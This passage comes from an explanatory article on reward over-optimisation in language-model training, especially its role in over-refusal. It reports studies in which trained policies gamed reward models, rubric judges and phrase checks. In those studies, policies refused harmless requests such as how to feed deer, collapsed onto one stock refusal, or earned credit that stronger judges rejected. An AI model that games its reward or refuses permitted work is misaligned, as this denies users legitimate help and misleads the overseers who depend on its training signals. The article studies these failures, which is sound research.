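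In the 0.15-nat example, 99% of the policy's responses are the same as before, so the average quality has hardly changed even though the average score has risen sharply. Kwa and colleagues call this outcome catastrophic Goodhart. Their theorem shows that such policies exist, not that training would produce one, and they think a real training run would more likely raise the score and the KL divergence together. They also prove that if errors are light-tailed and independent of quality, and quality has no upper limit, then weakening the KL penalty raises the quality of the best policy without limit.

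They then checked whether scores from two open reward models, one with 1.4 billion parameters and the other Starling 7B-alpha, have heavy or light tails. Starling's scores for 16,000 responses from a Llama chat model looked roughly normal, as did the smaller model's scores for 30,000 strings of random text. Starling's scores for random text were harder to interpret but were consistent with a light tail. The team also searched for text that Starling would overrate. Using the best example they found in 1% of responses would have increased KL divergence by more than 13 nats and the average score by less than 0.03. This is decent evidence against heavy tails in these two models, though a better search might find worse cases.

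If a reward model's errors are independent of quality, a better response is always at least as likely as a worse one to clear any given score, so selecting on the score can never bring average quality below where it started. Even when these independent errors are heavy-tailed, quality rises for a while and then sinks back only to its starting level. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, call Goodhart's law weak when heavy optimisation is useless for the true goal and strong when it does harm. The strong form requires errors that are related to quality.

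Majka and El-Mhamdi construct a family of examples in which the largest errors tend to fall on the worst responses. As the required proxy score rises, the average quality of the responses that reach it drops towards its minimum. Surprisingly, quality drops faster in these examples when the errors have a lighter tail.

### Responses unlike the training data

Gao and colleagues think most of the fall in their experiment came from the policy moving towards responses unlike those in the reward model's training data. Manheim and Garrabrant call this extremal Goodhart. For example, if longer answers are always better in the training comparisons, the reward model may learn to reward length without limit. The policy's answers then get longer, and the score keeps rewarding the extra length after it stops helping. In its other experiments, the team had seen policies give very long answers to questions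 that needed short ones.

On this reading, α reflects the regressional loss and β reflects the breakdown on unfamiliar responses. The proxy score rises roughly in a straight line with d, and the regressional loss is the amount by which α falls short of that line's slope. This interpretation fits the finding that β was smaller for larger reward models, which presumably generalise better. It is plausible, but the paper doesn't test it by checking which responses the proxies got wrong.

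Kwa and colleagues reach a compatible conclusion from the mathematics. They found light tails, and light-tailed independent errors can't produce a fall, so they suggest that errors in Gao's reward models depended on quality. The dependence can be quite subtle. In an example from one of their footnotes, quality follows the standard normal distribution. The proxy scores very good and very bad responses (beyond 1 in either direction) exactly right. For the middling ones it adds a normal error with a variance of 4. The error is light-tailed and averages zero at every level of quality, yet working through the numbers gives a rise and a fall:

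| Keep responses that score above | Their average quality |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.56 |
| 1 | 0.74 |
| 2 | 0.57 |
| 4 | 0.32 |

Excellent responses raise the average when the score needed to pass is low, but when it is high, almost every response that passes is a middling one that the reward model happened to overrate. The footnote gives 0 as the value that the average eventually approaches. It should be 1, because the best of the middling responses predominate at extreme scores. The average still has an upper limit, which it would not have if the errors were independent.

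The two remaining kinds of Goodhart effect matter less for these curves. In causal Goodhart, the proxy rewards something that correlates with quality but doesn't cause it. For instance, informative answers may be longer, but padding an answer doesn't make it informative. In adversarial Goodhart, the policy manipulates the proxy. Gao and colleagues judged their models too weak for that and warned that the fitted curves might not hold for stronger ones. Their policies were GPT-3 models with at most 6 billion parameters, so today's developers can't assume that their own models are too weak to manipulate the proxy.

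### How much gain can the comparisons support?

*Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) gives a rule for how far to optimise against a reward model trained on M comparisons. The best achievable gain in quality grows roughly as the square root of K or log M, whichever is smaller, where K is the KL budget in nats.

They derive it from a deliberately simple model. There is a large stock of possible responses whose qualities are independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. Each prompt makes a random fraction p of them relevant. The policy knows the results of M comparisons and picks one relevant response. Its expected gain over a policy that chooses blindly is at most

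σ √(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

The bound combines two separate arguments. For the KL budget, the authors use a standard inequality from information theory, which limits how much an average can rise when a distribution moves by K nats. Applied to normally distributed quality, it gives, for every positive number t,

gain ≤ K/t + tσ²/2

The right-hand side is smallest when t = √(2K)/σ, where it equals σ√(2K). A budget of 2 nats therefore allows a gain of at most two standard deviations, and a budget of 8 nats allows at most four. Because this limit grows with the square root of the KL divergence, there is good reason to plot quality against that square root, as Gao and colleagues did.

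The data limit quality because M comparisons cover at most 2M different responses, of which about 2pM are relevant to a given prompt. The comparisons provide no information about other responses, so choosing one of those gives average quality. The policy can at best choose the best of the 2pM responses or, if they are all poor, fall back on an average one. The best of N normal draws is expected to exceed the mean by at most σ√(2 log N), and counting the fallback as one more candidate gives a bound of σ√(2 log(1 + 2pM)). The logarithm appears because exceptional responses are so rare under a normal distribution that finding a slightly better one takes many times more candidates.

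The bound is close to what a policy can achieve. If the developer picks √(2M) responses and compares every pair, the results rank them completely. Choosing the highest-ranked relevant response then comes within a factor of about √2 of the bound when K and M are large. The paper shows that noisy labels don't change this.

More comparisons raise the ceiling on the gain only a little. With p = 1, meaning that every response is relevant to every prompt, the ceiling is 5.16 standard deviations for 300,000 comparisons and 5.59 for three million, so ten times the data raises it by about 8%. If only one response in a thousand is relevant, the ceiling is lower, and ten times the data raises it by 17%. The rule also suggests a limit for the KL budget, since with p = 1 and 300,000 comparisons, a budget beyond 13.3 nats can't raise the ceiling.

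In the theory, quality levels off rather than falling. The proxy gives each response the best estimate that the comparisons allow, and selecting on such an estimate doesn't make responses worse on average. With real reward models, quality can fall, so experiments tested whether the height of the peak still follows the rule.

Their gold model, a 70-billion-parameter reward model from NVIDIA, labelled up to 300,000 pairs of responses to 1,000 real chatbot prompts. The team trained proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on increasing amounts of this data. For each proxy, they found the peak gold reward on 128 new prompts, using best-of-n sampling with up to 8,192 draws. They also tried reweighting the sampled responses by the exponential of their proxy score, which approximates the target of reinforcement learning with a KL penalty.

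With noise-free labels, a straight line in √(log M) explained 97% to 99% of the variation in the peaks (R²). When random noise changed a third of the labels, it explained about 95% to 96%. Lines in M and √M fitted far worse, explaining 57% and 80% respectively for the smallest proxy. Plain log M fitted almost as well as √(log M). For the smallest proxy, they explained 99.0% and 99.2% respectively, and with noisy labels log M was marginally ahead. However, √(log M) had a clear statistical advantage for the larger proxies. Under either form, each tenfold increase in data gives developers a similar, modest improvement.

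The experiment supports the shape of the rule more than its constants. Choosing among 8,192 draws uses only 8 nats of KL. With p = 1, the KL budget would have been the tighter limit from about 1,500 comparisons onwards, so more data could not have raised the ceiling. But the peaks kept rising up to 300,000 comparisons, so either few comparisons were relevant to any one prompt or the proxies learned much less from them than the theory allows. This experiment didn't train a policy either, and reinforcement learning can reach responses that sampling from the starting model never would.

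### Over-optimisation without a separate reward model

Many developers now skip the reward model and train the policy on the comparisons themselves. The best-known method is direct preference optimisation (DPO). It takes the formula for the best policy under a KL penalty and solves it for r:

r(x, y) = β log( π(y | x) / π₀(y | x) ) + a term that depends only on the prompt

DPO substitutes this expression into the Bradley–Terry loss, where the last term cancels. The loss then depends only on the policy's own probabilities, so the policy is in effect its own reward model. Training raises the probability of preferred responses relative to rejected ones.

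Direct alignment methods such as DPO don't train a separate reward model, but quality still rises and then falls. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) trained models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts. They used DPO and two related methods, IPO and SLiC, each with seven values of β, which sets the strength of the KL constraint. GPT-4 compared the summaries with human-written ones. Under all three methods, win rates rose with KL divergence up to a point and then dropped. The runs with the loosest constraints did best after only a quarter of the data and then got worse. The smallest model began to over-optimise almost immediately, while the largest showed little or no sign of it under IPO.

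Gao's formula for reinforcement learning fitted these win rates well, with half the error of a quadratic in the KL divergence. Gao's best-of-n formula, a quadratic in d, fitted about equally well, so the data don't favour either formula.

Rafailov and colleagues trace the problem to the comparisons, which constrain the policy very little. The loss depends only on the relative probabilities of responses that appear in the data. Their smallest example, adapted to the fireworks request, shows how this could affect refusals. Suppose one annotator prefers the hard refusal to the partial answer, another prefers the partial answer, and nobody has compared either with the full answer. If the starting policy gives all three the same probability, the loss is at its minimum whenever the hard refusal and the partial answer are equally likely. This is true of a policy that gives each of them half the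 time, and also of one that gives each of them 1% of the time and the full answer 98% of the time.

In a toy version of the problem, the probability of the responses in the data fell as training went on, and a substantial share moved to responses that the data didn't contain.

Comparing fresh responses during training covers some of these gaps, but quality can still peak and then fall. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) trained story-writing policies with online DPO, in which the policy keeps generating new pairs of stories and a judge model picks the better one. A separate 32-billion-parameter judge provided the gold ratings on the Elo scale. In one run, with a 4-billion-parameter judge that reasoned in writing before each verdict, the policy's rating peaked at 803 and fell to 501 by the end. Across eight matched settings, policies lost an average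 of 130 points from their peak by the end of training when the judge reasoned first and 60 when it answered straight away, even though the reasoning judges had been more accurate on a fixed test.

The size of the policy mattered more here than in Gao's experiment. With a reasoning judge, the 8-billion-parameter policy peaked after about 130 training steps and the 4-billion-parameter one after about 320. The larger policy may have found the judge's weaknesses sooner. This comparison is in training steps rather than KL divergence, so it doesn't strictly conflict with Gao's finding. In a separate series of runs with a judge that answered straight away, the loosest of five KL constraints gave the highest gold rating. Those policies were apparently still improving, so a tighter constraint would only have limited their improvement.

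### The gold reward is also a model

All of these curves share a weakness because their gold reward came from a model. Gao's design measures how far a proxy departs from the gold model that labelled its data, but it can't measure how far the gold model departs from people's judgements. Gao and colleagues call this the main limitation of their work. The riddle is a small example of this gap. The answer that earned 0.55 at 30,000 draws was about potholes, and the gold model preferred it to "A sponge".

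The gold model and the proxies also often have a common origin. Gao and colleagues built both from GPT-3 models, and Raychev and colleagues built both from Qwen3. If the two share a blind spot, a policy can exploit it and the gold reward will rise along with the proxy reward. Raychev and colleagues may have found an example in a policy that began 94% of its stories with the same line when its gold rating was highest. A judge that is given two stories at a time can't detect that pattern, but a person who read twenty would notice it.

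They also used a different, much larger model to compare the best stories from policies trained with the two kinds of judge. The gold model had favoured the policies trained with judges that answered straight away. The larger model chose those policies' stories in 42 of 80 comparisons, which is too close to half to confirm the ranking. Even clear agreement would have been weak support, because the larger model was another Qwen3 model.

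If the proxy and gold reward models both overrate refusals, the gold reward could hide over-optimisation completely. Mu and colleagues' first reward model scored refusals of harmless requests almost as highly as helpful answers. If they had used it as the gold model, a policy that refused more and more often could have kept a high gold reward throughout training. The prompts behind the published curves were general instructions, Reddit posts, chatbot questions and story ideas, and none of the curves shows refusals separately.

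## What does over-optimisation look like in refusal training?

There is no published over-optimisation curve for refusals, so the evidence comes from the replies of policies trained for too long or against a poor reward. Their failures range from adding a comforting sentence where it doesn't belong to giving nearly every prompt the same refusal.

### Harsh and comforting replies in early models

The oldest example here dates from 2022, when Bai and colleagues found that if training went on too long, Constitutional AI policies could become overly harsh towards people who sent harmful prompts, or could add the same comforting words, such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for", to most of their replies. Asked whether white people are superior to other races, the policy firmly rejected the idea and gave reasons, but then added "You are valued and worthy exactly as you are" and offered to listen.

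That sentence might suit somebody in distress, and a feedback model choosing the friendlier of two replies could easily favour it. Since the model judged one pair at a time, it couldn't detect that the policy was comforting everybody. The team rewrote some of the principles to discourage over-reactive or accusatory replies. This seemed to help, judging by the team's reading of the output.

The same project came close to measuring over-optimisation of refusals. Crowdworkers compared snapshots of each policy from different points in training, with instructions to prefer a thoughtful reply to an evasive one if both were equally harmless. The harmlessness score of the policy trained on older human labels fell late in training. Bai and colleagues suspect that this policy had become increasingly evasive, a habit it had probably learned from those labels. On that reading, the old labels were the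 proxy and the new instructions were the gold standard, and optimising for the proxy eventually made the policy worse by the gold standard.

A falling harmlessness score doesn't prove that a policy refuses too much. A second policy, trained only for helpfulness, also lost harmlessness points late in training, probably because it had become more willing to help with dangerous tasks. Finding out why a score fell requires reading the policy's replies.

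Long training can also make a policy's responses less varied. In *Specific versus General Principles for Constitutional AI*, Kundu, Bai and colleagues (2023) needed pairs of clearly different responses to compare. They used a helpfulness-trained policy from partway through its training, because a policy that had trained for longer gave less diverse responses. The same loss of variety could turn a good refusal into boilerplate, though their observation wasn't about refusals.

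### A refusal to explain how to feed deer

The 2022 examples involved sensitive prompts. In 2025, Miao and colleagues published a more extreme case, in which a user asks how to set out food for wild deer. After supervised fine-tuning, the model gave four sensible tips, including a reminder to check local rules. The team then trained it with PPO against an ordinary reward model, without a KL penalty. The resulting policy apologised, declined to engage with "harmful behavior", then discussed substance use and mental health. By the end it kept repeating that the user could "reach out for help and support".

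A remark about the popularity of Japanese and Korean cars drew a similar lecture. The policy's reply about deer opened with "I'm sorry, but I cannot fulfill your request", and so did its replies to users who wanted to buy marijuana online or embezzle money from an employer. Refusing was right in those two cases, but the refusals had got worse. Before reinforcement learning, the model had declined to help with embezzlement and suggested that a user with concerns about money at work talk to a supervisor or the HR department. Afterwards it still declined, so a count of refusals would show no change, but it dropped the suggestion and mentioned the US National Suicide Prevention Lifeline instead.

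The reward model may have learned from comparisons in which good replies to troubled users apologised, appealed to ethics and offered support. The replies alone can't show which of these features raised the score.

With a KL penalty and the same reward model, the policy answered the deer question normally. This suggests the failure required both a flaw in the reward model and a policy that had moved far enough from its starting point to exploit it. It doesn't show that a penalty works better than stopping early, because an earlier snapshot of the run without a penalty might have answered normally too. Miao and colleagues chose these examples to illustrate the problem, so the examples don't show how common it was.

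### When refusing is the better bet

A reward model doesn't reveal why a refusal scores well. Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning*, wrote their rewards by hand, which makes the incentives easy to see. They trained Qwen3-VL, a family of language models that accept images, to respond to questions about pictures. Each question had a label of risky, benign or ambiguous. The simplest reward checked whether the reply contained a refusal phrase and scored it according to the label:

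| Label | Refusal | Answer | Gain from refusing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risky | +3 | −3 | +6 |
| Benign | −1.5 | +1.5 | −3 |
| Ambiguous | +2 | +0.5 | +1.5 |

The policy doesn't see the label. Suppose a question is risky with probability p and otherwise benign. The average rewards are then

refusing: 3p − 1.5(1 − p) = 4.5p − 1.5

answering: −3p + 1.5(1 − p) = 1.5 − 4.5p

Refusing gets a higher reward when 9p > 3, where p is the chance that the question is risky. A policy that is unsure of the label should therefore refuse whenever p exceeds one-third, even if it gives the question a 60% chance of being harmless.

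Refusing has an even larger advantage when a question might be ambiguous. If the question has a 50% chance of being benign, a 30% chance of being ambiguous and a 20% chance of being risky, refusing leads by 0.15 points.

The reward also subtracted 0.01 points per word. A 10-word refusal loses 0.1 points and a 100-word answer loses 1 point, which gives refusing a further advantage of 0.9 points. This lowers the threshold from 33% to 23%, so a penalty unrelated to safety can make a policy more cautious.

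A threshold of one-third is correct if helping with a risky request is twice as bad as refusing a harmless one, and some developers would give harm even more weight. Yao and colleagues made the reward lopsided on purpose, to see how it would affect training. The row for ambiguous questions is harder to defend, because their own reference replies to these questions give an answer and a brief safety note, yet the reward is 1.5 points higher for refusing.

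### Hacking rates by model size and reward

A much larger model, Qwen3-VL-235B, provided the better measure of quality. It received each reply with the label and a reference reply, and classified the reply as hacking if it was a needless refusal, used a short template, didn't address the question, or was safe but unhelpful compared with the reference. Appropriate refusals of risky questions didn't count as hacking.

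The team compared the simple reward with two richer ones. The second reward reduced the points for refusing and answering and added up to 3 points for using words from the reference reply. The third also gave points for mentioning things visible in the image and took points away for words that matched neither the image nor the reference. These are the shares of replies that the judge marked as hacking when the questions were clearly risky or clearly benign:

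| Reward | 2 billion parameters | 4 billion | 8 billion | 32 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal check only | 42.6% | 33.2% | 19.1% | 18.3% |
| With words from the reference | 25.5% | 16.6% | 14.5% | 11.9% |
| With words for the image as well | 27.7% | 20.0% | 17.2% | 14.1% |

The rates rose when Yao and colleagues added ambiguous questions to both the training set and the test set. Under the simple reward, the rate rose to 48.1% for the smallest model and 39.3% for the next smallest. Under the second reward, it rose to 30.6% for the smallest and 15.8% for the largest. They attribute the increase to the reward's behaviour at the border between safe and unsafe, but part of it may reflect a harder test.

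The second reward's improvement probably came mostly from the points it gave for matching the words of a reference reply. Its points for refusing and answering would, on their own, still favour refusing once the chance of risk exceeded 36%, a threshold barely higher than before. But the reference reply to a benign question is a normal answer, so a stock refusal uses hardly any of its words, while a reply that uses a quarter of them earns 1.5 points. On a risky question the reference is a short refusal, so a refusal still scores well.

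The third reward did worse than the second at every size. A policy could score points under it by naming objects without using them to answer the question. Even a needless refusal could score points, for example by mentioning the knives in a picture of a kitchen.

Larger models hacked the reward less, which fits the one-third rule, because a model that recognises risky questions with confidence seldom has to guess. But even the 32-billion-parameter model got worse when trained with the simple reward. It gave a worse reply than before to 54.9% of the questions, and its average quality fell by 0.64 points on a ten-point scale. The smallest model's average quality fell by 0.98 points. It declined steadily while the proxy reward climbed, instead of rising first as in most published curves, so any amount of training with this reward made the model worse.

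The second reward raised average quality at every model size, but the largest model gave worse replies than before to 26.4% of the questions.

Yao and colleagues also argue that training created new failures. They looked at the questions on which the trained policy earned more reward than the starting model, and in several settings hacking was more common there than overall. This shows that gains in reward tended to go with hacking, but not that the failures were new, because the measure doesn't account for whether the starting model's reply was also bad. The direct comparisons of quality before and after training are better evidence.

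The hacking rates include more than refusals, so 42.6% isn't an over-refusal rate. The second reward gave higher scores to replies that resembled a reference, and the judge also compared replies with a reference, so some of the apparent improvement may be closer resemblance rather than better quality. A Qwen model also wrote the references, so the policies, the references and the judge all came from the same model family.

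### One phrase worth five points

In a stress test, the same team tried a reward that did not depend on the question. It gave +5 for the exact sentence "I'm sorry, I cannot assist with that request", +1 for any other reply containing "sorry" or "cannot", and −1 for everything else. Replies of more than 15 words lost points. The highest-scoring policy would therefore answer every question with that exact refusal.

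A KL penalty of the usual size can't prevent this. The team set the penalty's coefficient, β, to 0.04. By the standard formula for the best policy, a 6-point lead in reward then multiplies the odds of the sentence by e^(6/0.04) = e¹⁵⁰, or about 10⁶⁵. Even if the starting policy wrote the sentence once in a billion replies, the best policy would write almost nothing else.

How far the policies went in that direction depended on the training algorithm:

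| Algorithm | 2 billion parameters | 4 billion and 8 billion |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 48–53% hacking | 48–53% |
| RLOO | 67–68% | 67–68% |
| DAPO | 67.2% | 48.5% and 45.5% |

RLOO, or REINFORCE leave-one-out, compares each reply's reward with the average of the others in its group. If one reply in eight contains the sentence and the other seven earn −1, its lead is 6 points. GRPO also divides by the spread of the group's rewards, which reduces the lead to about 2.6, however large that reply's reward is. Yao and colleagues think this division diluted the extreme reward and slowed the policy down. They may be right, but the algorithms differ in other ways too. Training also lasted only two passes through 500 prompts, so GRPO's policies may have been moving towards the same behaviour more slowly.

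The hacking rates understate the damage because a refusal is a good reply to a risky question, so even a policy that always gave the same refusal would be hacking only on questions that deserved an answer. On benign questions, the RLOO policy gave worse replies than the starting model 79.5% of the time with 2 billion parameters and 86.1% of the time with 8 billion.

The test shows how far a policy will converge on one wording when the reward specifically favours it. No developer would use this reward, though, and the test can't show how often realistic rewards lead to such a collapse.

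### Recognising refusals by their wording

More practical methods also rely on lists of phrases. *AlphaAlign* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) trains a model to reason about whether a prompt is safe and then answer. Each training prompt needs only a label, harmful or harmless. A program searches the final answer for phrases such as "I'm sorry", "I cannot", "As an AI" and "I am not", and counts any match as a refusal. A refusal earns points on a harmful prompt and loses the same number on a harmless one. For harmless prompts, a reward model also scores the replies, and those that score above the group's average without refusing earn a bonus.

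The check is fast and gives the same result every time, but it examines only the wording. These invented replies show how it can go wrong:

| Prompt | Reply | What the check finds |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful | "I'm sorry your first attempt failed. Try this method." | A refusal, which earns points |
| Harmful | "Please speak to a lawyer before you do anything." | No refusal, so no points |
| Harmless | "I cannot recommend this recipe highly enough." | A refusal, which loses points |
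| Harmless | "Questions like this are best left to experts." | No refusal, so no penalty |

The last case matters most for over-refusal. The penalty discourages the listed phrases, but a policy can avoid them and still decline to help. The helpfulness bonus helps somewhat, because an evasive reply will usually score below average. But a below-average reply gets zero instead of losing points, so evasion still scores higher than an open refusal. The check also gives every recognised refusal of a harmful prompt the same score, whether it is a thoughtful explanation or a stock apology.

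The evaluation may also have had the first of these blind spots. Zhang and colleagues measured how often attacks succeeded by applying the refusal check to replies before passing them to Llama Guard. If a match was enough to count a reply as safe, both testing and training would have missed harmful instructions that followed an apology.

In the reported results, the success rate of PAIR, an automated attack that rewrites harmful prompts to get past a model's defences, fell from 44% to 0.2% against the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model. Acceptance of harmless prompts rose from about 89% to 91% for two 3-billion-parameter models. It fell from 96.3% to 93.1% for the 7-billion-parameter model, so that model's refusals of harmless prompts nearly doubled, from 3.7% to 6.9%.

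The earlier calculation helps explain why over-refusal didn't increase everywhere. The reward for a correct refusal equals the penalty for a needless one, so refusing is worthwhile only if the chance of harm is above one-half, and the helpfulness bonus raises that threshold further. But Zhang and colleagues also trained only briefly. They got large gains in fewer than 200 steps, tested the policy every ten steps and kept the best version. Their results therefore don't show how the policy would behave after longer training, which would give it more chance to exploit the gaps in the phrase list.

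A missing answer can also be mistaken for a refusal. Sahoo and Shenk (2026), in *Better Call Reward*, trained a model on yes-or-no legal questions with a reward for citations, legal jargon and length. The share of replies with a properly formatted answer fell from 90.0% to 10.9%, and accuracy fell from 50.0% to 7.2%. The paper's title calls this "strategic abstention". However, the reward favoured replies longer than the limit of 256 tokens (the word fragments a model generates), and the prompt asked for the answer at the end, so replies grew until the limit cut the answer off. Sahoo and Shenk acknowledge that they can't yet distinguish this from a learned habit of not committing to an answer, and suggest testing the trained model with a higher limit. For now, the study is good evidence that the model hacked the reward for length, but weak evidence that it learned to abstain.

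### When one part of the reward stops changing

A policy can go wrong even if every part of the reward measures what it should. Kim and Kumar (2026), in *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards*, wanted a model to explore dangerous interpretations of a prompt in its written reasoning and then give a safe answer. They expected that exploring these interpretations would make the model better at recognising harmless prompts.

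On harmful prompts, the first version of the reward added a score for harmful reasoning, capped at 0.3, to a score for the safety of the answer. GRPO then applied the total to every word of the reply. Harmless prompts had a separate reward for helpfulness.

The safety score reached its maximum early in training. The reasoning score continued to vary, and from then on it dominated the updates. Four invented replies to one harmful prompt show how this happens:

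| Reasoning score | Answer safety | Total | Push on every word |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1.00 | 1.05 | −1.07 |
| 0.10 | 1.00 | 1.10 | −0.53 |
| 0.15 | 1.00 | 1.15 | 0 |
| 0.30 | 1.00 | 1.30 | +1.60 |

All four answers are equally safe, but GRPO strongly reinforces the words of the last one because the reasoning before it was more harmful. GRPO also divides by the spread of the rewards, which turns small differences in reward into full-sized updates.

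In the experiment, the reasoning on harmful prompts became far more harmful than the method required. The change spread to harmless prompts, and the answers to them became less helpful. Kim and Kumar report that over-refusal also worsened, and they attribute the spread to using one policy, with one KL budget, for both kinds of prompt.

The first attempt left out replies whose answers were already as safe as possible. The reasoning became less harmful over time, the opposite of the intended effect. In the starting model, safe reasoning and safe answers tended to go together, so training for safe answers also made the reasoning safer.

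Process rewards, which score part of a reply instead of the whole, worked better. The reasoning score now affected only the words of the reasoning, and the safety score only the words of the answer, with a separate group average for each. The team also skipped any reply whose answer score equalled the group's average, so the example above would produce no update. With these changes, the reasoning became moderately more harmful, as intended, and the answers stayed safe.

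Kim and Kumar compared the finished models using a score from 0 to 1 that combines resistance to attacks with willingness to answer harmless prompts. Models trained with process rewards scored 0.930, those trained with the single total 0.910, and those trained with an ordinary reward for safe answers alone 0.892. The version with the troubled training curves therefore beat the ordinary reward. The score is a quadratic mean, which slightly favours uneven performance. A model with 1.00 for safety and 0.80 for willingness gets 0.906, while a model with 0.90 for both gets 0.900. A gain of 0.02 doesn't by itself show that a model refuses fewer harmless prompts.

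### Over-refusal without a reward model

Over-refusal can also arise when there is no reward to over-optimise. In *Discern Truth from Falsehood*, Lu, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained three base models using only supervised fine-tuning on 20,000 ordinary instructions and 1,000 harmful prompts paired with refusals. As training went on, the models refused harmful prompts more often, but also harmless prompts that resembled them. The two larger models resisted over 90% of the harmful prompts but refused over 20% of the harmless look-alikes. The probability of refusing even an ordinary prompt about how hurricanes form temporarily rose to about 10%.

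The explanation lies in how one training example affects another prompt. Let g(x) be the gradient of log P(refusal | x), the direction in which the parameters must move to make a refusal of prompt x more likely. A small training step on a harmful prompt x changes the chance of refusing another prompt x′ by roughly

change in log P(refusal | x′) ≈ η · g(x′) · g(x)

where η is the size of the step and the product of the two gradients measures how far they point the same way. If they are closely aligned, learning to refuse one prompt also teaches the model to refuse the other. Lu and colleagues measured a related kind of similarity. It was high between harmful prompts and their look-alikes from the start and hardly changed during fine-tuning, so they conclude that the model acquired it in pretraining.

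They also tested this by adding a training stage before the same fine-tuning, which taught the model to represent harmful prompts and harmless look-alikes differently in its middle layers. On OR-Bench, a benchmark of harmless prompts that look harmful, the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model then answered 71% of the prompts, compared with 34% without the extra stage. Safety was almost unchanged, at 94% against 95%. Putting look-alikes into the ordinary fine-tuning data raised the share of OR-Bench prompts answered only to 53%. Both the data and the model's ability to tell the two kinds of prompt apart therefore mattered.

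In *Revisiting Over-refusal in Safety-aligned Large Language Models*, Chen, Hao and colleagues (2026) ask why a model may refuse look-alikes, which are harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones, even when its training data answers them correctly. Refusals are repetitive, so the gradients from harmful examples point in similar directions and add up, while the gradients from more varied helpful answers scatter. For look-alike prompts, the gradients from harmful examples were closer to the gradient for refusing than to the gradient for the correct answer. An update meant for harmful prompts can therefore make refusing a look-alike more likely relative to answering it. In Llama-2-7B-Chat, the team could distinguish the model's representations of harmful and look-alike prompts at layer 13, but these representations increasingly overlapped in deeper layers.

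Correct examples still produced most of the improvement. This Llama model answered 26% of the prompts on a hard version of OR-Bench. Ordinary fine-tuning on 500 examples, including 100 correctly answered look-alikes, raised that to 66%. Chen and colleagues' method, which changes the gradients and separates the representations, raised it to 77%. Llama 2's chat models had already been trained by reinforcement learning with reward models, so some of the overlap the team found could have come from that stage. Lu and colleagues' results with base models are clearer evidence that over-refusal can appear without a reward.

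Similarity between prompts doesn't easily explain the deer case. Nothing in that question resembles a harmful request, and the model answered it both after supervised fine-tuning and after reinforcement learning with a KL penalty. Similarity alone also doesn't explain the image experiment, where replacing the simple reward with the second one cut the smallest model's hacking rate from 42.6% to 25.5% on the same questions.

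The two explanations are compatible. If a model represents harmless and harmful prompts similarly, it often can't tell them apart, and the reward then determines whether refusing gets a better score on average. Because the gradients for similar prompts overlap, rewarding a refusal on one prompt can then make refusals more likely on others like it.

A high over-refusal rate in a finished model doesn't show that training over-optimised the reward. To find out, a developer would have to measure the rate before reinforcement learning and at several points during it. If the rate is already high at the start, the earlier training data and the model's representations are more likely causes. If it rises with the proxy reward, the reward is the first thing to check.

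## Do written rubrics and stronger judges remove the problem?

Rubrics and better judges remove some of the errors that policies exploit, but policies trained with them have still learned to raise their scores with answers that other judges rate as worse. Rubrics also help developers see why a reply scored well. If a policy responds with a lecture on substance use when asked about feeding deer, a developer with an ordinary reward model can only guess which features of the reply earned its score. With a rubric, the developer can read the judge model's separate verdict on each written criterion.

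### The reward as a share of criteria met

Most rubric rewards use the same formula:

reward = Σ wₖgₖ / Σ wₖ

Here wₖ is the weight of criterion k, and gₖ is 1 if the judge finds that the response meets it and 0 if not. A criterion can also describe a fault, in which case the response earns the weight by avoiding it. An invented rubric for the fireworks request might give 4 points for leaving out the circuit's figures, and 2 points each for explaining the general principle, pointing to safety standards and including a warning:

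| Response | Criteria met | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Hard refusal | Leaves out the figures | 0.4 |
| Partial answer | All four | 1.0 |
| Full answer with a warning and a mention of the standards | All except leaving out the figures | 0.6 |

*A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (Shan and Shao, 2026) lists readability and control among the main attractions of using rubrics. People can see why a response scored well, and developers can change what they reward by editing text. Wang and colleagues argue that reward hacking often arises because a reward reduces quality to too simple a signal, and that written criteria narrow the loopholes. OpenAI's Rule-Based Rewards had already applied a similar idea to refusals.

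A written rubric can still contain a loophole, even when its criteria are visible. In the table, the dangerous full answer scores higher than the hard refusal because the points for the explanation, the standards and the warning make up for giving away the figures.

### Credits that stronger judges reject

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) set out to separate two possible faults, a judge misapplying a good rubric and a judge correctly applying a bad one.

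To measure the judge's errors, they trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on medical and scientific questions, each with its own rubric. One judge supplied the reward during training. A panel of three frontier models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) graded the same responses against the same rubrics, but only for evaluation. Every 25 training steps, the team took the criteria that the training judge had newly credited since the previous check and calculated what share of them, by weight, all three panel members rejected:

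| Training judge | Medicine | Science |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini (weak) | 39%, rising to 65% | 63%, rising to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B (strong) | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

By the end of the medical run with the weak judge, about two-thirds of the policy's new credit was for things that no panel member could find in its answers. With larger policies of 14 and 32 billion parameters, the share again started near 39% and rose by about 25 points.

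The measure is somewhat noisy. A criterion counts as new even if the policy met it earlier, missed it at the last check and then met it again, so some of these credits reflect chance differences between responses. But requiring all three panel members to reject a criterion keeps the count conservative.

HealthBench, a benchmark of medical conversations with criteria written by doctors, was a more independent check. With the weak judge, the policy's score rose from 0.214 to 0.293 by step 200, then fell to 0.277 by step 450. The drop was about a fifth of the gain, although the paper puts it at a quarter. With the strong judge, the score reached 0.319 at step 350 and barely fell afterwards.

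A fixed test would have shown little sign of such a large difference. Mahmoud and colleagues compared the judges' verdicts with those of medical experts on about 3,200 criteria, using macro-F1, a measure of agreement that weights passes and fails equally. GPT-4o-mini scored 76.3, GPT-OSS-120B 80.2 and the panel's unanimous rejections 80.5. The gap was only about four points on these answers, which came from other models, but once a policy had trained against the judges, their rejected credit differed by more than 40 points.

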